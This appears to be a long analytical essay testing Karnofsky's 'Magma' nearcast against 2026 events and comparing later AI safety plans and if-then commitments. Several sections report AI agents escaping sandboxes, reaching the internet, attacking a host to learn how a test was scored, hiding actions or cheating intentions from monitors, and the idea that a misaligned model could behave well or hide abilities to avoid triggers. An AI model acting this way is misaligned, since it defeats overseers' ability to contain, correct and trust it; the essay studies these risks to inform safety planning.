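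That difference could make a small lead grow quickly. Suppose Magma is two months ahead, and its AI then doubles the speed of its research while its rival keeps its old speed. After six months, Magma has done 12 months' work and the rival has done six, so Magma's lead has grown from two months' work to eight. But if the rival's AI also doubles its speed, the rival can do the missing two months' work in one month, which halves the time Magma has for precautions.

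The rankings don't rule out a six-month lead when it matters, but a planner who relies on one needs a reason to expect it, such as evidence that one company's AI helps its researchers far more than its competitors' AI helps theirs. Without such evidence, the ten-week version of the safety programme, which seemed like a hedge, should be the main plan.

### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky also assumed that Magma could delay on purpose, and in 2026 real companies did. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the main pause lasted two weeks. Also in August, Anthropic said it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

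In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions.

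Anthropic's next delay was longer and had a different cause. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that the company wanted its safeguards to meet a higher standard before it trained a stronger model, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He denied that any safety incident had caused the delay.

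This is much closer to what Magma does in the nearcast, because Anthropic stopped before a problem forced it to. It also used the time for some of the work on Karnofsky's list. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal, and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to recover part of the lost time.

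Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Having new shareholders evidently didn't prevent a short delay. They might object more to a year-long delay, or to one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

All these delays are short by the nearcast's standards. OpenAI's two main training pauses total 25 days, about a seventh of six months, and Anthropic's six-week delay is about a quarter. A company can patch software and move staff in that time, but it probably can't invent a new alignment method and retrain a large model with it. Magma should therefore do its slow research while training continues, and save the pause for work that requires stopping, such as rebuilding the computers its models run on.

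Withholding a model from the public also doesn't stop a company from using it to build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a new model this way, according to Ya Libnan. A 90-day wait would take up about half of each cycle for a company that finishes a new model every six months, and nearly all of it for one that finishes a model every three months. In the second case, each model would be nearly obsolete before it could help build its successor. The rule would slow the fastest companies most, which is presumably part of its purpose, but it would also make them more inclined to keep using an older system they trusted less.

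### Whether rivals were equally cautious

A company with no technical lead can still delay if its closest competitors are about as careful as it is. Karnofsky included this possibility in 2022, and in the autumn of 2026 it briefly seemed to describe the industry. On 12 September, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By then, OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

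However, sharing an opinion doesn't give anyone extra time. Magma needs its rivals to hold back when it does. Two days after OpenAI's September pause began, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic must have prepared the launch long before, and an 11-day pause was too short to give it much of an advantage. Still, the episode shows that other companies don't automatically pause when one careful company does.

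Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test, because rivals have time to respond. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. Such an agreement could help with later models, but it wouldn't protect Anthropic's position between November and January.

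Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, though competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump all make it harder. Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply, but there were no new laws by the end of November, 11 weeks after his first essay. The signatories of September's voluntary White House accord had at least set some dates, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

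Magma also can't easily rely on its rivals being similarly cautious when several of them are about as advanced as it is. If Magma needs four rivals to wait, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four wait is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Each is also less likely to wait if it expects one of the others to go ahead. To rely on them waiting, Magma needs a way to check what they are training, as well as their assurances that they are worried too.

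When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. Judging by the public rankings, that policy would rarely have required a pause. Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, which was more cautious than its policy required, but its rivals couldn't have counted on that.

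### From human approval to automatic marking

Karnofsky summarised Magma's training as giving an AI a thumbs up or a thumbs down. By late 2024, developers were adding a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer could mark, such as maths problems with known answers and programs that had to pass tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this approach in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek rewarded a model only for correct answers and the right format, and the model's score on a difficult maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering. For the version it released, DeepSeek also used a later stage of training based on human preferences.

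This makes the thumbs-up picture misleading, but it does less damage to Cotra's argument, because her method always allowed for automatic scores. The mistakes a model can exploit are now more likely to be in a test than in a person's judgment.

In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to break into computer systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated and found that the agents had developed what Cotra's summary calls a "universal cheat". METR thought the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents were looking for weaknesses in an automatic scorer, so they didn't have to flatter or mislead judges the way Alex does in Cotra's story.

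The change also moved developers away from the process-based training that Karnofsky had suggested, which rewards sensible plans rather than results. Automatic marking usually rewards the result, regardless of how the model reached it.

Magma should therefore pay people to pass its tests without doing the work, and fix every test they beat this way. It would also need to keep some tests hidden, because a model trained repeatedly on the same ones can learn their weaknesses. The advice about human judges and debate between AI systems still matters for work that a computer can't check, such as advising on strategy or judging whether a safety argument is sound. That is some of the most important work in the nearcast. If most training rewards results that a computer can check, a model may become very good at improving AI before it becomes reliable at helping people control AI.

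### Whether people can see inside the models

Karnofsky assumed that people would understand little of what happens inside a model. Researchers have made real progress since then. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps one of the company's models took to produce an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Their tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

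Such tools can still help with an audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. This is encouraging for Magma, which has full access to its own models. However, the researchers had planted the aim, and the teams knew they were looking for something. Magma would have to show that a model has no dangerous aim, which is much harder than finding one that exists.

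The long written reasoning of newer models gave supervisors a source of evidence that the 2022 plan didn't have. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a weaker model could often tell from a stronger model's reasoning that it was cheating. Sometimes the stronger model wrote that it was going to cheat. But when the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to leave them out and often went on cheating.

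Even without that pressure, written reasoning leaves out a lot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. More training on automatic scores could also make the reasoning harder to read, because those scores don't reward clarity. An early version of R1 mixed several languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek fixed this by rewarding the model for keeping to one language, which made it slightly less capable.

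Supervisors still relied on monitoring in 2026, with mixed results. When OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, the agents found ways to reach the internet but no easy way to do so while hiding from its monitors. During an earlier review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the repairs.

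Magma still can't read a model's goals reliably, and most of Karnofsky's precautions remain necessary. He suggested that a tool for reading internal states may be more useful for testing than for training, and this now has some experimental support, at least for written reasoning. Magma should leave the reasoning out of its training scores where it can, and check regularly whether the reasoning still matches what the model does.

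### Warning signs from agents that left their test environments

In Cotra's story, Magma keeps Alex on its own servers during training, and engineers can easily shut it down. She made this assumption to simplify the story, but the incidents of 2026 show that it was too optimistic. In several of them, agents that companies were still training or testing reached outside systems, so planners can't assume that a model is harmless until it is deployed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

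These incidents gave people the kind of early warning that Karnofsky hoped for and Cotra feared they might waste. In her story, Magma penalises the bad behaviour and carries on, but OpenAI stopped training, repaired its systems, let outside researchers investigate and told other organisations what had happened. This is close to what Karnofsky recommended after a failed audit, and better than the minimal effort Cotra assumed.

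However, most of the repairs that OpenAI described concerned containment. It blocked internet access, fixed software and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting agents down. These precautions are sensible, but they limit an agent's opportunities to misbehave without showing that it would behave well if it had them. Fewer incidents in 2027 could therefore result from better containment rather than safer models. Magma would need to decide beforehand how to tell the difference, for instance by using tests that offer a convincing chance to escape and never training on them.

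The incidents are also weak evidence for Cotra's most serious prediction, that a more capable model would try to take over. An agent that breaks into a computer to get a better score is doing what she expected on a small scale, but it need not have any long-term plan to take power. The incidents do make careless optimism harder to defend, because they show that capable models will cross clear boundaries to get a result.

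### How near transformative AI is

By late 2026, some real executives could argue that they, like Magma's leaders, were about a year from transformative AI, and the evidence for this had grown quickly. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4. In 2026, METR estimated it to be at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tests weren't reliable beyond 16 hours.

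Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a longer test, MirrorCode, which gives an AI system up to several weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch. Some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model's score of 56% is impressive, but the test specifies exactly what the finished program should do. Research seldom has such a clear target, so Naam's objection to tidy tests applies here too.

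The developers' own figures are more directly about research. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is hard to check. Automating that share of the work would also have a limited effect by itself. If those tasks used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to remove half of the work, or also speed up the work that people still do.

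OpenAI said in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar limit in an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

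These findings fit together if AI has become good at carrying out research but is still poor at judging what is worth doing and whether a result is right. Nobody knows how long that will last. Transformative AI is therefore much nearer than it was in 2022, but "knowably" is too strong. A company that waits for its leaders to agree that transformative AI is a year away may have less than a year left by then. The advice to Magma for the final year is more useful as a list of things to finish as soon as possible.

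### How much else has changed

Karnofsky's limits on background change were loose, and all of them still held in December 2026. AI couldn't fully automate science, growth was below 30% a year, and nobody had a decisive strategic advantage.

AI has become a very large business without yet transforming the economy. Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to a source quoted in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026), which is less than a tenth of 1% of world output. Adoption has been steady and fairly slow. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Magma could still plan around familiar customers, suppliers and banks.

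Cotra's assumption about the pace of research has failed inside AI companies. In her story, research keeps roughly its 2022 pace until Magma deploys Alex, even in software engineering and machine learning. But Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. METR's November estimate also suggests that Anthropic's progress has sped up, although more money and computing power may have contributed.

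Security may be the next part of the background to change. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Ya Libnan reported that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and the American government said such discoveries didn't pose an immediate and widespread threat. The discovery is far from an overwhelming advantage, but a company that found a practical attack would have a secret that governments and criminals badly wanted. Magma would then need to protect its models from determined spies well before any of those models could automate science.

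Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) suggests that AI may already have changed the world a great deal by the time its biggest dangers arrive, so planners should ask what it will change first. On the evidence so far, that will be AI research. Magma would enter its last year with AI writing most of its code and running many of its experiments, so it would have to decide how far to trust its systems before it had a transformative one. It would also have more help with safety work than Karnofsky assumed, provided it had checked those systems before using them for that work.

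## How plans of 2023 to 2026 used the method

Between 2023 and 2026, several people published plans for handling transformative AI that look a lot like the Magma nearcast. They assume that AI able to automate research will arrive within a few years, in a world much like their own, and ask what should be done about it. It is less clear how many got this approach from Karnofsky, because someone who expects such AI in three years has little reason to imagine a very different world, whether or not they have heard of nearcasting.

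### Signs of influence

The best evidence that a plan drew on the nearcasting series is an author who says so, as Shlegeris did for his 2023 talk and Lifland and Siegmann did in their extension of the nearcast. A distinctive name or phrase is weaker evidence, because the author may have picked it up elsewhere. Shared assumptions are weaker still, especially if they are common among people who never read the series.

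The name Magma is much stronger evidence that a plan's author borrowed from the series than the assumption of a world like today's. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts with even odds that the author borrowed. If 95% of borrowers would assume a world like today's, and so would 80% of other people who expect AI soon, that assumption raises the chance of borrowing only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. If 20% of borrowers might call the company Magma, and only one in a thousand other people would, that name raises the chance from even odds to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.001), or more than 99%. The name could still have come from Cotra, who used it before Karnofsky.

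### Plans with a visible link to the nearcast

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he imagined a developer that expected to build AGI by 2027 and promised to carry out his plan, as long as it delayed the developer by no more than three months. He wanted to have the best possible plan ready. He mentioned Karnofsky's list "in his 2022 nearcast" and a checklist by Sam Bowman of Anthropic as earlier attempts. He found both insufficient for the stakes, but didn't think they were meant as extensive plans.

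Hobbhahn knew the nearcast and wanted something better. He didn't say that he had taken his method from it, but his procedure is much the same. He assumes that by 2027 AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company, that one or a few American projects lead, and that developers still train transformers, with a great deal of reinforcement learning. He also assumes that the only tools safety researchers have are improved versions of their current ones.

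He then says that, at a minimum, the model's weights must be secure against theft and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming successfully. If both conditions hold, that AI might do 100 years' worth of safety research in less than a year, and the company could use this research to make its next system safe.

Much of his advice depends on whether people can still read a model's written reasoning and trust it. If they can, he would rely mainly on monitoring it closely. Otherwise, he would rely on *AI control*, meaning precautions designed to work even if the model is scheming. To keep the reasoning readable, he would have companies accept running costs twice as high for ordinary uses and up to five times as high for high-stakes ones. He noticed that this might be inconsistent, because a company that won't wait more than three months may not pay those costs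 either. Anyone writing a nearcast can make the same mistake by assuming that a company is impatient in one part of the plan and patient in another.

Josh Clymer used the name Magma for the responsible developer in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025), a plan that appeared about four weeks after Hobbhahn's post. He doesn't explain where the name came from, and says only that conversations with many people inspired the content. But he had commented on a draft of Hobbhahn's post, as had Shlegeris and Greenblatt, and his own post links to it, so he was in close contact with people who knew the nearcast. His Magma's main goal is also to prevent a takeover, which makes it more like Karnofsky's cautious company than Cotra's careless one.

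Clymer's advice is very different. In his scenario, Magma is within a few months of the leading developer, and somebody will be able to automate AI research within three years. He wants Magma to improve its models almost as quickly as it can until AI makes software research more than about three times as fast. He expects models built before that point to be too weak to pose much extreme risk, and he doubts that rivals would slow down if Magma did. Meanwhile, he wants Magma to spend most of its safety budget on preparation, particularly raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research and building extreme security.

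After that point, Clymer would always choose a long pause agreed with other developers if one seemed possible. If not, and Magma is among the leaders, it should go on to automate its research. If a rival is about to leave it far behind, it should "self-destruct", which means giving up the race and using its remaining resources for safety and advocacy.

This contradicts the nearcast less than it seems to, because Karnofsky's scenario begins roughly where Clymer's period of fast development ends. But it does conflict with Karnofsky's 2023 advice that companies avoid unnecessary acceleration well before that point.

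### Plans that share its premises

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, uses wording very close to Karnofsky's in *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024). He assumes that transformative AI, if it is possible, will probably arrive by the end of the decade, when business, politics and culture are still "not wildly different from today". He doesn't mention Karnofsky or nearcasting, and says that more people and writings influenced him than he can keep track of. Bowman was stating what he thought would probably happen, while Karnofsky adopted a similar assumption mainly to make his questions answerable.

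Bowman divides the work into three "chapters". Before transformative AI, Anthropic has to prepare its tests, safeguards and security, and be ready to pause. Once it has such AI, it should get the AI to do much of the remaining alignment research, which he calls "our homework". Bowman lists no tasks for the last chapter, in which models are far better than people, because he expects the company to have made its most important decisions by then.

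One commenter on the checklist thought it needed a clearer account of how it would end. The commenter wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between AI that matches top human experts and AI that vastly exceeds them, and worried that a government handed the decisions at that point would immediately build the stronger system. The commenter put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at about 35%, which is lower than Bowman's "probably" suggests but still high enough to plan for.

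Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), says it is plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. It therefore calls for an "anytime" approach, made up mostly of precautions that a company could quickly add to its current way of training models. Karnofsky had suggested an "anytime alignment" perspective in February 2022 for much the same reason. Both may have borrowed the word from computer science, where "anytime" has long described programs that can be stopped at any moment and still give a usable answer.

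Shah and colleagues use the assumption to choose between kinds of research. They favour rougher safety methods that are available sooner over methods that might come with strong theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. They propose training the model to be aligned and, as a second line of defence, monitoring it and restricting its access in case the training fails. The model they have in mind matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

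They differ from the nearcast on takeoff. They assume that AI abilities will grow without large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, even if progress is very fast in calendar time. This lets them test their approach on each generation of AI before the next. If a single step led from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they think they would very likely have missed some major problem. Cotra's story about Magma describes something fairly close to that jump.

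In 2025, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog also assumed that time would be short. Ideally, before relying on early AGI for research, the company would understand alignment well enough to know whether its training had worked. They thought the company was unlikely to reach this understanding in time, and even less likely to know that it had. Karnofsky proposed audits and varied supervisors for this problem, but anyone working on these models would run into it.

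Unlike the other plans of 2026, the AI Futures Project's Plan A grew out of the group's own *AI 2027*. *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan's "linchpin" as a joint system of AI regulation with China. The American government seeks this system in the late 2020s, after realising that it can't control events while the race continues. Lifland had worked on the Magma nearcast before he joined the project, so its members knew the method, but that doesn't show that they used it for Plan A.

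Anthropic's revised scaling policy of February 2026 is more directly connected to nearcasting, because Karnofsky led the revision. It is a company policy rather than a scenario, but it too makes the company's lead important in deciding whether to pause.

| Plan | Arrival | Who acts | Training | Lead or delay | Main advice | Link to nearcasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, September 2024 | Probably this decade | Anthropic, or a similar company | Pre-training and fine-tuning | No figure, but close to the front | Prepare safeguards, then use AI for alignment research | Similar premise |
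| Hobbhahn, January 2025 | 2027 | One or a few American projects | Transformers with much more reinforcement learning | At most three months' delay | Protect the weights, and make sure the first AI researcher isn't scheming | Names the nearcast |
| Clymer, January 2025 | By early 2028 | Magma | Not specified | Within a few months of the leader | Keep up, prepare, then pause together if possible | Uses the name Magma |
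| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Plausibly by 2030 | Google DeepMind | Current methods for large models | Not specified | Train for alignment, and guard against failure | Shares the word "anytime" |
| Anthropic's revised policy, February 2026 | No date | Anthropic | Not specified | A pause depends on a significant lead | Adopt some safeguards alone and recommend others to the industry | Karnofsky led the revision |
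| Plan A, 2026 | Late 2020s | The American and Chinese governments | Starts much as in *AI 2027* | An agreed delay | Regulate AI jointly | Similar method, and Lifland's earlier work |

### From an imaginary company to an employer

Karnofsky's Magma is a fictional company, so he could advise it to give up a profitable lead without offending colleagues, but Bowman and the DeepMind researchers were writing about their own employers. This has clear advantages, because they know what their companies can do and can help carry out the plan. For example, DeepMind already had a policy of testing its models for dangerous abilities, so Shah and colleagues could build on it instead of inventing one.

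It is harder to consider giving up when the company is real. Bowman wanted Anthropic to prepare for a pause of unknown length, and accepted that such a pause could threaten the company's survival. But he also said that staying close to the frontier was perhaps its top priority in the first chapter of his plan, subject to its safety rules. Clymer was writing about an imaginary company, and could make its self-destruction one of three main outcomes.

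One reader thought Clymer's Magma sounded most like Anthropic. Another doubted that self-destruction would achieve much. This second reader considered OpenAI the leader at the time, and gave perhaps a 15% chance that the other important actors would listen if it shut down after its AI did something extremely dangerous. The reader expected them to ignore Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. This is a serious problem for Clymer's advice, because he recommends self-destruction mainly to companies that are falling behind, and their departure would put the least pressure on others.

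### Shorter leads and a missing agency

Karnofsky gave Magma, his hypothetical AI developer, a lead of 6 to 24 months over its competitors. Hobbhahn's developer will accept a delay of three months, and Clymer's Magma isn't necessarily ahead. Greenblatt later wrote a separate plan for each of several leads. Varying the lead improves on Karnofsky's nearcast because it shows which advice still holds when the lead shrinks.

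A shorter lead also makes a plan depend more on AI. Clymer gives the example of AI that makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, which he counts as about six years of progress (10 × 8/12 is 6.7). If the company had only three months, the same speed would give it 2.5 years of progress, and research would have to go at about 27 times its normal speed to reach 6.7. The company would also have less time to check the AI's work.

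These plans mostly left out IAIA. Hobbhahn assumed no major treaties and no large changes in American or British law. A commenter on his post accepted that this was plausible, but pointed out that it ignored everything people might do to make governments act. The commenter sketched an alternative that relied on government. It involved preparing specific people to explain the risks to senior officials, and working out what the other companies should do if one gained an insurmountable lead, such as merging with it. The commenter cited the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as an example of how suddenly governments sometimes change course.

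DeepMind's plan leaves out what Shah and colleagues call structural risks, which arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact and which no single developer could prevent. They say that technical work is only half of what is needed. Bowman kept one part of IAIA, the use of widely trusted outside organisations to judge whether a company's case for a model's safety was good enough. He thought this was the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't address directly. Plan A's joint regulation goes much further and would give governments powers that Karnofsky only hoped IAIA might have.

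Dropping IAIA makes a plan easier to start, because a company doesn't have to wait for anyone else. But it also removes the part of the nearcast that dealt with careless rivals. Hobbhahn's two minimum conditions could both hold at one company while another, with worse security and no monitoring, released a dangerous model.

### Karnofsky's own route

Karnofsky gradually moved from scenarios towards rules and projects that real companies could adopt. His playbook of June 2023 sorted useful work into alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. Each could help in several futures, so readers could choose something to do without accepting the whole Magma scenario.

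The next step was the *if-then commitment*, which Karnofsky described in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. For instance, if a model could guide a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to prevent ordinary users from easily getting it to do so.

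According to *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, METR first formulated this request to companies in early 2023 with help from advisers including Paul Christiano. The resulting documents were initially called responsible scaling policies, the name Anthropic still uses. Karnofsky helped develop the advice for these documents, so his nearcasting may have shaped the idea, but METR's role means the idea isn't simply a product of his nearcasting series.

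Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, published that October with Robert Wiblin's interview of him, summarises three ways he thinks a leading company can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy, make responsible behaviour an advantage in hiring, and tell the world what powerful models can do. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he worked at Anthropic partly because he was married to its president. He said that a nonprofit's main strength is its independence, and nobody would have seen him as independent.

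Karnofsky's newer advice emphasizes precautions that take a company almost no time. This is a large change from 2022, when Magma had a lead and had to decide how to use it. He compared the newer approach to campaigns for farm animals. Persuading companies one at a time to buy only cage-free eggs worked much faster than changing the law, and he guessed that companies had kept at least about half of their pledges. He acknowledged that the approach works only where such a precaution does real good, and that it improves the situation without making it good. He still saw no way to reach a truly low level of risk without government policy.

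By then he was also more hopeful that things could go well by luck. 80,000 Hours reports that he put the odds of this at roughly 50/50 even if people remained reckless. He hoped that AI of about human ability could do "millions of person-years" of useful work in a few months, before anyone built something much stronger. That would take a great many copies. Hobbhahn expected companies to have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. Working at human speed for three months, they would do between 2,500 and 250,000 person-years of work. Even a million of them would have to work several times faster than people to do millions of person-years in that time.

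### What if-then commitments fix

If-then commitments remove one weakness of a nearcast, its dependence on a date. An executive who expects transformative AI in 2027 and one who expects it in 2040 can agree today on what to do if a model passes a certain test. If no model ever passes it, the company will have spent little. The commitments also consist almost entirely of triggers, which the nearcast lacked.

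They work badly for precautions that take a long time, however. Bowman wanted a buffer, so that a test would give its warning well before the danger appeared. The necessary size of the buffer follows from how quickly models improve. If an ability doubles every *T* months, the company tests for it every *m* months and the precaution takes *s* months to put in place, the ability can grow in the meantime by a factor of:

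2^((*m* + *s*)/*T*)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, and that this length doubles every four months. If the company tests every six months and a precaution takes three months to put in place, task length can grow by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, in those nine months. The company should therefore act when a model can do 35-hour tasks. But if the precaution takes two years, the factor is 2^(30/4), or about 181, and the company has to act when a model can do tasks of just under an hour, a level that leading models passed some time ago.

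A company in that position has to start building before it has a test result, based on what it expects to happen. A nearcast is one way to form that expectation. Extreme security is the obvious example. Hobbhahn thought two or three years was probably too short to do everything a RAND report recommends against the most capable state attackers, so companies would have to choose what mattered most.

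Planners also have to choose the right trigger. Bowman thought that early transformative AI would need protection from all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. The commenter who asked for a clearer ending wanted protection from those attacks too, as soon as AI made Anthropic's researchers more than five times as productive. People can test whether a model has reached that point, but to decide whether it is the right point, they have to imagine who would want to steal such a model and what the thief would do with it.

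A trigger can also fail to go off. Karnofsky told Wiblin that a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong. If it stayed helpful and honest for long enough, people would make it more capable and put it in charge of more and more, until it no longer needed to hide. A commitment to act when a model misbehaves would never apply to such an AI, which is a good reason to tie the strictest precautions to what a model can do, even if its behaviour has been perfect. A model could still avoid triggering those precautions by hiding its abilities.

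A trigger also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promise. Keeping it may require a delay that competitors won't match, which is part of the reason Anthropic loosened its own policy.

### Whether fast progress explains the plans

Perhaps these plans would have appeared without the nearcast. Most of them came out in late 2024 and 2025, two years or more after Karnofsky's series but soon after models improved sharply at reasoning. Hobbhahn says he had given about a 30% chance that models would be held up by the difficulty of making good use of extra computing time when they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 convinced him that this probably wouldn't happen. If Karnofsky's series had prompted the plans, more of them would probably have appeared in 2023, when Shlegeris gave his talk and few other people were writing plans.

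People had also reached some of the same conclusions independently. In August 2022, the month the series began, OpenAI published an approach to alignment that relied on AI systems to help with the research. OpenAI is unlikely to have taken this idea from Karnofsky, so its appearance in later plans is weak evidence of his influence.

Beliefs about dates also suggest that nearcasting did not spread widely. Karnofsky offered it to people who thought transformative AI might well be decades away, and Cotra didn't expect her own story to come true. Hobbhahn's dates, however, are his median forecast, and Bowman thought transformative AI would probably arrive this decade. Both assumed it would arrive in a world like today's because they expected it to. If the method had spread widely, more people with late forecasts would be writing plans for an early arrival.

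AI progress doesn't explain why Clymer named the company in his plan Magma, or why an author would state the longest delay that a company will accept. Hobbhahn also argued that people with later forecasts should have a plan if they gave his dates more than a 10% chance. Karnofsky made the same case for preparing in 2022, when an early arrival seemed much less likely.

The nearcast's traceable influence is therefore mostly on a small group of researchers who read one another's drafts. Hobbhahn's post spread the question more widely. He had asked for a prize for the best short-timeline plan, and in July 2025 a post linking to his announced a contest for better AGI safety plans. Another post that linked to his, published in March 2026, was titled "AI Safety Has 12 Months Left".
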